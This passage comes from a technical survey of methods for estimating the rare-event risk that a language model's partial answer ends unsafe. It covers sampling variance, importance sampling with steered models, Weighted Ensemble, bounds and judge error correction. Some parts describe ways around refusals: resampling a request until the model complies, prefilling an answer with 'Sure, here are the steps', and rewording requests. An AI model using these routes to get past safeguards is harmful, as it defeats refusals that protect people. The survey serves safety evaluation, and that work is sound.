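Larsen recently sampled 20 whole answers to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Each answer was labeled "refuse", "partial" or "comply". Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had answers with different labels. Part of this variation comes from the "partial" label. Averaged across models, the share of requests with mixed labels was 24.9% with all three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe, and 11.4% when they counted as safe.

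These percentages are much higher than the 3.6% in Huang and colleagues' experiment, mainly because they measure something different. Larsen counts a request if even one of its 20 labels differs from the rest, so the total is another measure that grows with sample size. If an answer has a constant 5% chance of being unsafe, 20 runs will produce mixed labels 64% of the time and five runs 23% of the time. Yet the estimated risk of such an answer would almost never reach 0.5.

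Larsen also asked how many runs are needed to recover the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests, three runs for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three runs for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. As in the Qwen experiment, the smaller samples were subsets of the reference, so agreement necessarily reaches 100% at 20 runs. The majority label is also easier to estimate than the risk, because it is the same for a request that the model always refuses and one that it refuses 70% of the time.

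Borderline cases were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the 112 copyright requests. None of the 15 self-harm requests had agreement that low. It makes sense to sample more continuations for subjects where the line between safe and unsafe is unclear, since risks there are likely to fall in the middle of the range.

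An attacker can exploit the same variation by repeating a request. Among the 454 request-model pairs with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was two. This median excludes pairs with no compliant answer in 20 runs, so it doesn't apply to requests where compliance is too rare to appear in that many runs.

### Future risk as a fair game

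Larsen's runs all start at the prompt. Sampling from partway through a response also requires choosing which token to start from, and that choice depends on how risk changes as the response grows.

A prefix's risk equals the average of the risks one token later, weighted by the probability of each next token. This follows from grouping all possible answers by their next token. Every answer belongs to exactly one group, so the probability of an unsafe ending is the sum, over all groups, of the group's probability times the probability that an answer in that group ends unsafely. The same argument works for ten tokens ahead, or for the end of the answer.

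Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), which applies the idea to text generation, compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines the oracle potential as the expected value, given a prefix, of any number computed from the finished text. If that number is the judge's 0/1 label, the oracle potential is the future risk.

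Re and colleagues get more information out of each sample by using the probabilities that the model already computes for every possible next token. At each prefix, they take a rough formula for the expected outcome and average it over all the next tokens, not just the one drawn. If the formula were exact (the "oracle potential"), a single sample would give the exact answer. No one has the exact formula, but approximations cut the variance by a median of 36% when estimating the probability that a detector flags a text as watermarked. With that reduction, 16 samples would be about as informative as 25.

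The fair-game property can also be used to check a risk score. Over many sampled answers, the average of an accurate score should be the same at token 50 as at token 10, counting answers that have already ended at their final label. If the average climbs steadily, the early scores were too low. The check is invalid if the sample contains only answers that ended unsafe, because even an accurate score rises on average among them. In the earlier bomb example, the risk starts at 0.31, then falls to 0.05 if the next word is "understand" or rises to 0.70 if it is "gather". Of the answers that end unsafe, 90% have "gather" at that point, so their average risk rises from 0.31 to 0.64 in one token.

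### How large a jump can be

The current risk equals the average risk after the next token, weighted by each token's probability. This allows sudden jumps but limits how often they happen. If the risk is 0.02, the chance that the next token raises it to 0.9 is at most 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2%. If that chance is 2%, the other tokens must lower the risk to an average of about 0.002. The risk of an answer that begins safely will therefore usually fall slightly and, in rare cases, rise steeply.

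A similar limit holds for the whole answer. If the risk is 0.05 now, it will reach 0.5 at some later token in at most 10% of continuations. If more than 10% reached 0.5, more than 5% of answers would end unsafe, because at least half of those that reach 0.5 end unsafe. *Just on Time* (2026) uses the same property to limit the chance that a token chosen early would later have changed in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order. The limit applies to the true risk, but estimates from 16 continuations also vary by chance and can cross a cut-off far more often.

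The size of the movements adds up to a fixed total. Given the text so far, the expected change at each token is zero, which makes changes at different tokens uncorrelated. Their expected squares therefore sum to the variance of the final label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (r_{t+1}-r_t)^2\right] = r(1-r)$$

Here $r$ is the risk at the starting prefix. For the bomb prefix, the total is 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.214. The choice between "understand" and "gather" accounts for 0.101 of this, so one token resolves nearly half of the uncertainty and the rest of the answer resolves the remainder. When an early token accounts for most of the total, later tokens can account for only a little.

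The average of $r(1-r)$ over sampled answers never rises as the answers grow, so 16 continuations give a smaller error, on average, later in the answer. The error can still rise for an individual answer. If its risk moves from 0.02 to 0.5, the standard error with 16 continuations rises from 0.035 to 0.125.

### Finding the decisive token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for tokens at which the distribution of final answers changes abruptly. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer, and at each position they listed the probable alternative tokens, sampled a batch of completions after each one, and recorded the final answers. They combined the batches using the model's probabilities for the alternative tokens, then applied a statistical test to find the abrupt changes. They also weighted each completion by its probability, so their curves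 do not show the plain share of continuations that reached each answer.

On one question from HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34. At that token, most of the probability shifted abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Across seven tasks, the researchers found many abrupt changes, some of them at punctuation marks and spaces. The tasks did not measure safety, so we don't yet know how often such tokens occur in risky answers. But the results show that checking at fixed intervals, such as every 50 tokens, can miss where an outcome changes.

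Grouping continuations by their next token also gives a more precise estimate from a small sample. With 10 continuations after "understand" and 6 after "gather", weighted by the tokens' known probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the standard error for the bomb prefix is 0.085. Sixteen ungrouped continuations give 0.116, and it would take about 29 to match the grouped sample. Grouping helps only if the risk differs between next tokens.

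The fair-game property holds when the model samples each token from the same distribution that produces the continuations. It does not hold along a path chosen by greedy decoding, like the answer in Bigelow and colleagues' example. Greedy decoding always picks "understand" after the bomb prefix, so the risk always drops from 0.31 to 0.05. A researcher who takes prefixes from greedy answers and samples continuations at temperature 1 may see steady trends in risk that reflect the choice of path more than the model's usual behaviour.

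### Restarting an answer partway through

If a researcher cuts a sampled answer at token 200 and has the model continue from there with the same settings, the average outcome should not change, because the original ending was a random draw from the same distribution. Individual answers will differ, but as many should improve as get worse.

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They took a model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions and restarted them at tokens 25 and 200. The model was a version of Llama 8B trained with help from DeepSeek's reasoning model. Accuracy dropped substantially at both points. They conclude that the model commits to a path early and does worse when forced off it.

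The change in average accuracy probably comes from how they restarted the answers. Their introduction says they made the model pick an alternative to its top-ranked token, but the section on the experiment mentions only a newly sampled continuation. Resampling under unchanged settings should not have changed average accuracy, apart from sampling error, whereas ruling out the most probable token can change it. For the bomb prefix, ruling out that token would remove "understand" and leave "gather", so the measured risk would be 0.70 instead of 0.31. The 0.70 is the risk after an unusual choice of token, which is useful for studying attacks but is not the future risk of the prefix.

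Restarts can also give misleading results if the researcher selects answers by their endings. Some correct answers were lucky, so restarting only the correct ones will lower accuracy even when nothing else changes. Similarly, if the model continues prefixes taken only from answers that ended unsafe, some of the new endings will be safe. Neither result shows that the restart caused harm or improvement.

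Yang and Holtzman mainly measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It was about 12 before chat and safety training and about 1.2 afterwards, and it tended to fall as the answer got longer. When the branching factor is low, most continuations are similar, but a rare one can still be unsafe. In their example, a model picks one token with probability 0.99 and another, which leads to a completely different text, with probability 0.01. The branching factor is close to 1, and a sample of 16 continuations will miss the second branch 85% of the time.

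### How much the opening decides

According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a few tokens are typically enough to identify a refusal because refusals follow predictable patterns. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. Its method uses these early tokens to keep models from losing their refusals at high temperatures. It starts the answer with greedy decoding and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the system switches to ordinary high-temperature sampling; otherwise, it finishes the refusal and returns it.

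Yang and Holtzman offer indirect support from an experiment on ordinary tasks, which measured how varied the text was rather than whether it was safe. A Llama model without chat training wrote answers, and a smaller, chat-trained model supplied a word whenever the first was unsure. Most of these words came near the start, and the branching factor of the text after them fell. Openings such as "Sure" appear to lead the first model into narrow continuations that it could already produce.

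The Qwen experiment suggests that some answers could still turn out either safe or unsafe after ten tokens. If the first ten tokens always determined the outcome, every prefix would have a risk of 0 or 1, and the average of $r(1-r)$ would be zero instead of about 0.09. A service that sampled only at that point would miss what happened later to the undecided answers. A sensible plan for a limited budget is to sample continuations at one point within the first few tokens, and then again later only for answers whose risk was neither very low nor very high.

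That plan assumes the model wrote its own opening. Some interfaces let a user supply the first words of the answer, and then the limits on jumps no longer apply. The model might write "Sure, here are the steps" in response to a dangerous request only once in a thousand answers, but a user can insert those words every time. The risk estimate has to start after the inserted words, because continuations sampled from the prompt alone would almost never include them.

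## Estimating the risk when unsafe continuations are rare

When the future risk is 0.00001, a plain sample of 10,000 continuations has a 90% chance of containing no unsafe ending, which gives an estimate of zero. If the sample contains one unsafe ending, the estimate is 0.0001, ten times the true risk. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that plain sampling needs about a million samples, and even then the relative error is roughly 30%.

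A failure that occurs once in a million answers would occur 2,500 times a day on ChatGPT, based on the figure of 2.5 billion messages a day that Liu and colleagues cite. Low risks seem to be common among openly harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers from each of five open models to each of 313 such requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but at least one of its sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The higher figures are worst-case measures, because a single harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count, but they show how many requests carry a risk that a few samples would miss.

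Most methods for estimating small risks start from a fixed prompt, not from a partly written answer (a prefix). They also work unchanged for a prefix, because a language model computes each token's probability from all the text before it. The researcher adds the prefix to the prompt and treats the continuation as the answer, but the judge still reads the prefix and continuation together. The prefix must go at the start of the model's own answer, because the model would treat it as the user's writing if it were in the user's message.

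### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws continuations from a proposal distribution, typically a less safe version of the same model, under which unsafe endings are common. It then gives each unsafe ending a weight that corrects for the proposal's exaggeration:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w(y_n)\,J(R_n), \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model under study generates continuation $y$ after the prefix, $q(y)$ is the probability that the proposal generates it, and $J(R_n)$ is the judge's label for the full answer. Safe continuations contribute zero. The estimate is unbiased because each unsafe continuation is sampled with probability $q(y)$ and weighted by $p(y)/q(y)$, so it contributes $p(y)$ on average, as in plain sampling.

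Suppose a prefix has only two possible unsafe continuations: a numbered list of instructions and a story that contains the same instructions. The future risk is 0.00001. The table compares two proposals that each produce an unsafe continuation about half the time.

| Continuation | Model under study | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.000004 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.000008 |
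| Story | 0.000006 | 0.3 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 6 |

With the balanced proposal, every unsafe continuation has the same weight, here 0.00002. If 8 of 16 continuations are unsafe, the estimate is 8 × 0.00002 / 16 = 0.00001, with a standard error of 0.0000025. Plain sampling would need 1.6 million continuations for the same precision.

In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 continuations, the lopsided proposal produces about 500 lists and no story. The estimate is then about 0.000004, less than half the true risk, and the standard error calculated from the run is only 3% of the estimate. In the remaining runs a story appears, and its weight of 6 raises the estimate to 0.006, which is 600 times too high. The average over all runs is still the true risk, 0.00001, so the estimator is unbiased, but no single run gives an estimate close to it.

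Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-a}{a} + \frac{\chi^2}{a}\right]$$

The first part depends on $a$, the share of the proposal's continuations that are unsafe, and shrinks as $a$ grows. In the second part, $\chi^2$ measures how much the proposal's mix of unsafe continuations differs from the original model's. It is zero for the balanced proposal and about 180,000 for the lopsided one. The lopsided proposal therefore has 3.6 times the variance of plain sampling, even though half of its continuations are unsafe.

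Yang and colleagues point out that the weights in a run cannot show that the proposal covers endings that never appeared. In nearly every run with the lopsided proposal, all the unsafe endings have the same weight, as they would under perfect coverage.

Long continuations make good coverage harder. The weight of a continuation is the product of the ratios $p/q$ for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the proposal does, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

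### A less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues obtain their proposal by activation steering, which shifts a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) in a direction associated with some behaviour. Their shift makes the model refuse less often. It needs to be strong enough that unsafe answers are no longer rare, but not so strong that the steered model writes answers the original would almost never write.

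To keep the weights stable, the researchers bring the proposal closer to the original model. The proposal can sample each token from a blend of the steered and original models' probabilities, so it can produce any text the original could. The steered model can also generate only the opening, with the original model generating the rest. Every token after the switch then has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the weight. The researchers choose the strength of the shift, the blend and the switching point by searching over 10% of the requests, then use the resulting proposal for all of them. A researcher would probably have to repeat the search for prefixes taken from the middle of an answer, because the prefix may already determine whether the model refuses or complies.

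The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate risks of about 0.0001. At that risk, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

The evidence is weakest for requests with the lowest risk. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request. At a risk of 0.0001, those samples contain one harmful answer on average. The comparison also excludes requests whose samples contained no harmful answer, which makes the remaining reference values too high on average. Among the remaining requests with a true risk of 0.0001, the reference averages 0.00016. At a true risk of 0.00001, every remaining request has a reference at least ten times too high.

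Some published estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, far too low for plain sampling to check. High estimates are easier to confirm. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated risk rose from 0.0000009 to 0.19 with the most harmful rewording. When the researchers used plain sampling on the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear after fewer attempts. A very low estimate can't be checked this way, so it could mean either that the model is safe or that the proposal missed the most likely route to harm.

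Liu and colleagues show how a proposal can fail when the definition of harm widens. They had a small model continue children's stories and tuned the steering method to find continuations with a toxicity score of at least 5. The estimate for that cut-off was within about 3% of the reference. They then reused the same samples with a cut-off of 3, which also counts milder toxicity. The weighted samples now gave a risk of 0.000121, 58% below the reference of 0.000289, because the tuned proposal had concentrated on the more toxic stories. A provider that extends its content policy would therefore need a new proposal and new samples.

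Yang and colleagues reach much rarer events by training the proposal, which changes the model's parameters as well as its activations. A training signal makes the event more likely under the proposal, and a penalty limits how far the proposal moves from the original model. The signal doesn't have to match the event exactly, but one that is too broad wastes samples on texts that don't count, and one that is too narrow leaves part of the event uncovered, which the penalty cannot fix.

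For events with probabilities below 0.0000001, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. But these events were defined by the presence of particular tokens, which a program can check exactly, rather than by a judge's assessment of harm. Single estimates were also imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

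### Copying the dangerous partial answers

Splitting methods spend most of their samples on partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm. The researcher measures what share of partial answers reach a first stage on the way to an unsafe ending, copies those that do, and measures what share of the copies reach the next stage. Multiplying the shares from every stage gives the estimated probability of an unsafe ending. With five stages and a share of 0.1 at each, the estimate is 0.00001, but the researcher only has to measure shares of 0.1, which is easy.

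*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate a different probability, the chance that a random input makes a model choose a particular token. It also proposes a scoring rule that can handle estimates of exactly zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts a related technique to language models. The program generates many continuations in parallel. After each token, a "twist function" scores every partial text, and the program tends to copy texts whose score has risen and drop those whose score has fallen. Weights correct for this copying and dropping, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the scores are.

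The best twist function is proportional to the future risk. With a perfect twist function, about 90% of the copies in the earlier bomb example would continue from "gather", although the model chooses that word only 40% of the time. A researcher who knew the future risk at every token would not need to sample, so in practice the twist function is an approximation learned from data. Yang and colleagues note that training a twist function for a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, and finding them can itself be a rare-event problem.

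### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble sampling needs no training. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues apply it to language models. The procedure for a prefix is as follows.

1. Start with N copies of the prefix, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Propagate. The original model extends each copy by a set number of tokens, and the weights stay the same.
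3. Bin. Sort the partial answers into groups, or bins, whose members seem to have similar future risks.
4. Resample. Give every occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing from the bin's members at random, in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the new copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last stretch of text, which needs no resampling. Then add up the weights of the complete answers that the judge labels unsafe.

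Suppose there are eight copies, each with a weight of 0.125. After the first stretch of text, seven have begun to refuse and one has begun to comply. With two bins of four copies each, the refusing copies share a weight of 0.875, or about 0.219 each, and the complying copy is split into four with a weight of about 0.031 each. If one of those four ends unsafe and all the other copies end safe, the estimate is about 0.031. Eight plain samples could only have given a multiple of 0.125.

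The estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the texts. To see why, multiply each partial answer's weight by its future risk and add up the products. Before any text has been written, the total is simply the risk of the prefix. Propagation doesn't change the total on average, because the original model writes the text and its future risk is a fair game. For resampling, let a bin have total weight $W$ and $n$ places, and let member $i$ have weight $w_i$ and future risk $r_i$. Each place goes to member $i$ with probability $w_i/W$, and the new copy has weight $W/n$. The bin's expected total after resampling is

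$$n \cdot \frac{W}{n} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\, r_i = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

which is the total before resampling. The number of places cancels, and the choice of bins has no effect on the average. The program may even change the bins as it goes, provided that it uses only the text written so far and leaves no occupied bin without a place.

The choice of bins affects the spread of the estimates. Resampling one bin adds a variance of $W^2V/n$, where $W$ is the bin's total weight, $n$ is its number of places, and $V$ is the variance of future risk among its members. If all the members have the same risk, $V$ is zero and it doesn't matter which ones the program copies. If half the weight belongs to texts with a risk of 0.02 and half to texts with a risk of 0.9, a random draw can easily replace dangerous texts with harmless ones. If that bin has a total weight of 0.5 and four places, resampling it adds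 a standard error of 0.11. Good bins therefore group prefixes with similar future risk, but grouping them doesn't require knowing what that risk is.

Liu and colleagues first tried to sort the partial answers by the judge's score. This works poorly early in an answer because the score reflects harm already in the text more than harm to come. Their hybrid version starts by grouping partial answers with similar internal activations, then switches to the judge's score at a later checkpoint. Earlier research had found that these activations carry some information about how an answer will end.

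### What Weighted Ensemble gained

In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued the opening of a children's story about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in her living room. The opening breaks off mid-sentence, so it is in effect a prefix. The researchers generated 1,048,576 plain continuations, and a classifier labeled about 13 of them toxic. This gives a reference risk of 0.0000124, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.0000066 to 0.0000212. This interval is too wide to rank the methods by their published differences from the reference, such as 1% for one hybrid version and 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

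The spread over repeated runs is more informative. Each run in the table used 14,336 samples. The gain is the variance of plain sampling divided by the variance of the method, so a gain of 2 means plain sampling needs twice as many samples for the same variance. Liu and colleagues report gains only for Weighted Ensemble, but the same calculation works for the other two methods.

| Method | Mean estimate | Spread over runs | Gain |
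|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, from the binomial formula | 0.0000124 | 0.0000294 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, hybrid | 0.0000129 | 0.0000200 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 0.0000186 | 0.0000479 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 0.0000214 | 0.0000700 | 0.2 |
| Steered proposal | 0.0000167 | 0.0000372 | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0.0000137 | 0.0000431 | 0.5 |

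Only hybrid versions of Weighted Ensemble had a smaller spread than plain sampling. The spread of the hybrid version in the table was still larger than the risk, so a single run is unreliable. Reducing the relative error to 50% would take about ten runs, or 150,000 samples, compared with 320,000 for plain sampling. The hybrid version gave an estimate of zero in only 2.9% of runs, whereas plain sampling with the same budget would do so 84% of the time.

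About 77% of the hybrid version's final stories were toxic, so the gain of 2.2 seems surprisingly small. This is probably because many of the stories were copies with the same opening, which provide less information than the same number of independent stories.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run. They estimated the reference risks from 10,000 plain samples. The binomial formula gives the standard error of plain sampling with 1,024 samples.

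| Type of request | Reference risk | Hybrid estimate | Hybrid spread | Plain standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0223 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | 0.0076 | 0.0060 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |

At a risk of 2.6%, the method did no better than plain sampling, and at 3.8% it did slightly worse. At 0.25%, the spread of its estimates was less than half that of plain sampling, which would need about five times as many samples to match it. But the published spread comes from only five runs, so the true value at 0.25% could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.0004 and 0.0020.

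Twisted sequential Monte Carlo showed the signs of under-coverage on the same requests. For hate and harassment, its estimates averaged 0.0079, about a fifth of the reference, with a spread of only 0.0042. For illegal goods, all five runs returned zero, although a single run of plain sampling would return zero only 8% of the time.

Weighted Ensemble has an advantage when the definition of harm changes, because the original model writes all its text. In the story test with the wider definition, three hybrid versions gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while the estimate from twisted sequential Monte Carlo was 61% too low. The hybrid versions need access to the model's activations. With a closed model, the program could sort by the judge's score alone, but that version did worse than plain sampling on the cabinet story.

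### Extrapolating from mixtures of two models

Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe version of the model but needs no weights. It mixes the two models' logits in different proportions, measures how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original model. If mixtures containing 70%, 80% and 90% of the original comply in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of samples, the logarithm of the rate falls along a straight line, which predicts 0.01% for the original.

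The method's developers tested it on Qwen3-4B with harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to distinguish requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 samples from those it never complied with. Extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it outperformed importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. The straight line is a pattern observed for one pair of models, and other pairs may not follow it.

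A critic of the method objected that the two models may fail in different ways. For example, the original model might insult a user with one word in one answer in a million and with another word in one answer in 100,000, while the less safe version uses only the first word. Adding more of the less safe version makes the first insult more common but not the second. The extrapolation therefore gives a risk of one in a million, when the true rate is eleven times higher, and more samples would not correct the error. Importance sampling can also miss the second insult, but its estimates average out to the true risk over enough runs, as long as the proposal can produce both words.

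### Limits on the risk

Instead of an estimate, Davidov and colleagues seek a lower limit, with a stated guarantee, on the number of samples until the first unsafe one. They train a model to predict this limit from the prompt, then use a separate set of prompts to correct its predictions. The correction depends on how often the predicted limits fail, and sampling a prompt only halfway to its limit often doesn't show whether that limit fails. The method therefore selects some prompts at random, samples each of them up to its limit if necessary, and skips the rest. It gives more weight to prompts that had a low chance of selection, much as in importance sampling.

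The researchers tested this on the half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, using about 30 million continuations generated by Llama 3.2 1B. They aimed for 90% of the limits to hold, and the corrected limits came close to that at every sampling budget they tried. Once trained, the system reads a new half-sentence only once and needs no continuations.

The 90% guarantee covers prompts only as a group, so it doesn't establish the future risk of any one prefix. A limit of 1,000 samples would imply a risk of about 0.0001 for a prefix only if the limit held with exactly 90% probability for that prefix. Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90% may not apply to a group selected for its unusually low or high limits. A service would be selecting such a group if it used the limits to decide which answers need closer checks.

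*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compute a lower bound on the risk without sampling error. A program explores the tree of possible continuations, favouring branches that are probable and whose activations in the model resemble those of harmful answers. When the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the program adds the exact probability of that branch to a running total and stops exploring it. Because the branches it adds don't overlap, the total never exceeds the true risk, even if the search misses many harmful answers. The proof assumes that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows, so it would fail with a judge that changes its verdict when the answer ends in a disclaimer.

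For a question about how to rob a bank, the program showed that the risk for Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.4 was at least 0.0000013. It used 1,000 tokens, enough for only about 35 plain samples, which were all safe and gave a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0 to 0.10. The token budget excludes the work of the judge, which has to check every new branch. Many of the lower limits were too small to be useful, some below $10^{-30}$.

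Importance sampling, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Weighted Ensemble also provide a lower limit on the risk. Their estimates are never negative and average out to the true risk, so at most 5% of runs give an estimate 20 or more times the true risk. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true risk is more than a twentieth of the estimate. If a run on the cabinet story gave 0.0000129, the limit would be about 0.00000065. The methods provide no matching upper limit, because a run may have missed most of the unsafe endings. By the rule of three, showing that a risk is below 0.00001 still takes about 300,000 plain continuations, all of them safe.

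## How the judge and the sampling settings change the estimate

Showing that a risk is below 0.00001 takes 300,000 continuations. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would flag about 300 of them even if all were harmless. Sampling more would not help, because false flags would increase in proportion.

### What the measured share converges to

So far, $r$ has stood for the risk according to the judge. Let $p$ be the true risk, the probability that the finished answer really violates the policy. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. As the number of continuations grows, the measured share converges to

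$$r = p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

Huang and colleagues measured both rates for four judges on 1,000 answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, treating the dataset's labels as correct. One judge was CalibEval, a classifier they trained so that labeling continuations would take little compute. The values in the last three columns are calculated from their figures using the formula.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Share if p = 0 | Share if p = 0.05 | Share if p = 0.31 |
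|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibEval | 0.944 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.994 | 0.392 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.996 | 0.414 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.964 | 0.490 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

For a prefix with no real risk, the estimated risk would be 0.058 with CalibEval as the judge and 0.414 with GPT-5. GPT-5 would flag between six and seven of 16 harmless continuations on average. A service that stops a response when at least eight continuations are flagged would stop this harmless one 32% of the time.

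*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw share of continuations judged unsafe is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. False positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate $p$ equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 0.51 for CalibEval and 0.99 for GPT-5. By the dataset's standard, GPT-5 therefore overstates almost every risk.

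The judge's false positives distort worst-case measures more than averages. Even with CalibEval, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 16 continuations sampled from a prefix with no risk will be flagged.

### Error or a different policy?

The published accuracies imply that the dataset labels 500 of the 1,000 answers safe, and that GPT-5 flagged about 207 of those 500. These flags are mistakes only if the dataset's policy is the right one.

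The answers in PKU-SafeRLHF came from Llama models that Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had trained to follow instructions. People and AI models labelled the answers together, using 19 categories of harm. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels, and it had a TPR of 0.94 and an FPR of 0.077, close to CalibEval's figures. High agreement with the labels may therefore mainly mean that a classifier has learned this dataset's standard, which nobody had taught GPT-5.

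Each of the three general-purpose models flagged 39% to 49% of the "safe" answers. That looks more like a stricter standard than random errors, although judges can share the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, discussed below, describes harmful requests on which four judges nearly always agreed with each other but still disagreed with people.

Dataset labels can be wrong too. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models debate an answer using a written policy. The system flagged an answer that recommended cinnamon and raw egg for diabetes, which another safety dataset, JailJudge, labels safe. Under the policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, the answer counts as harmful misinformation. Adding OpenAI's usage policies to the MLCommons text raised one version's agreement with JailJudge's labels from 84.0% to 88.7% with the same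 underlying model, so the policy text affected the verdicts.

Some guard models let the user choose how strict the standard is. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label, "controversial", for answers whose safety depends on context or policy. Strict mode counts these answers as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. If five of 16 continuations are labeled unsafe and four controversial, the estimate is 0.56 in strict mode and 0.31 in loose mode. Kavumba and colleagues used strict mode to label the continuations for StreamGuard.

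GPT-5 flagged about 705 of the 1,000 answers and CalibEval about 501, so CalibEval caught at most 71% of the answers GPT-5 flagged. If a provider's policy matched GPT-5's verdicts, CalibEval would be the inaccurate judge. A provider can find out which judge suits it by having people relabel a sample of the disputed answers under its written policy. The judges' disagreement affects how to read the ProbGuard results, because Huang and colleagues used CalibEval to produce training targets but GPT-5 to count successful attacks.

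### Correcting for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, solving the earlier formula for $p$ removes the bias:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat r - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for estimating a model's failure rate, provided the TPR exceeds the FPR. If CalibEval flags 5 of 16 continuations, the corrected risk is 0.29. If GPT-5 flags five, the corrected risk is −0.17, because GPT-5 would flag more than five on average even if all 16 were harmless.

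Replacing a negative value with zero is sensible for a single prefix, but it biases averages upward. With CalibEval and 16 continuations per prefix, the corrected estimates for prefixes with no risk would average 0.025 after this replacement. Researchers who need an average should keep the negative values.

The correction changes low rates most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. That judge had a sensitivity (TPR) of 87.1% and a specificity (1 − FPR) of 96.8%. With those values, the correction lowers a raw share of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw share of 20% at 20%.

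The price is a larger variance. In the notation used here, the approximation that Lee and colleagues give is

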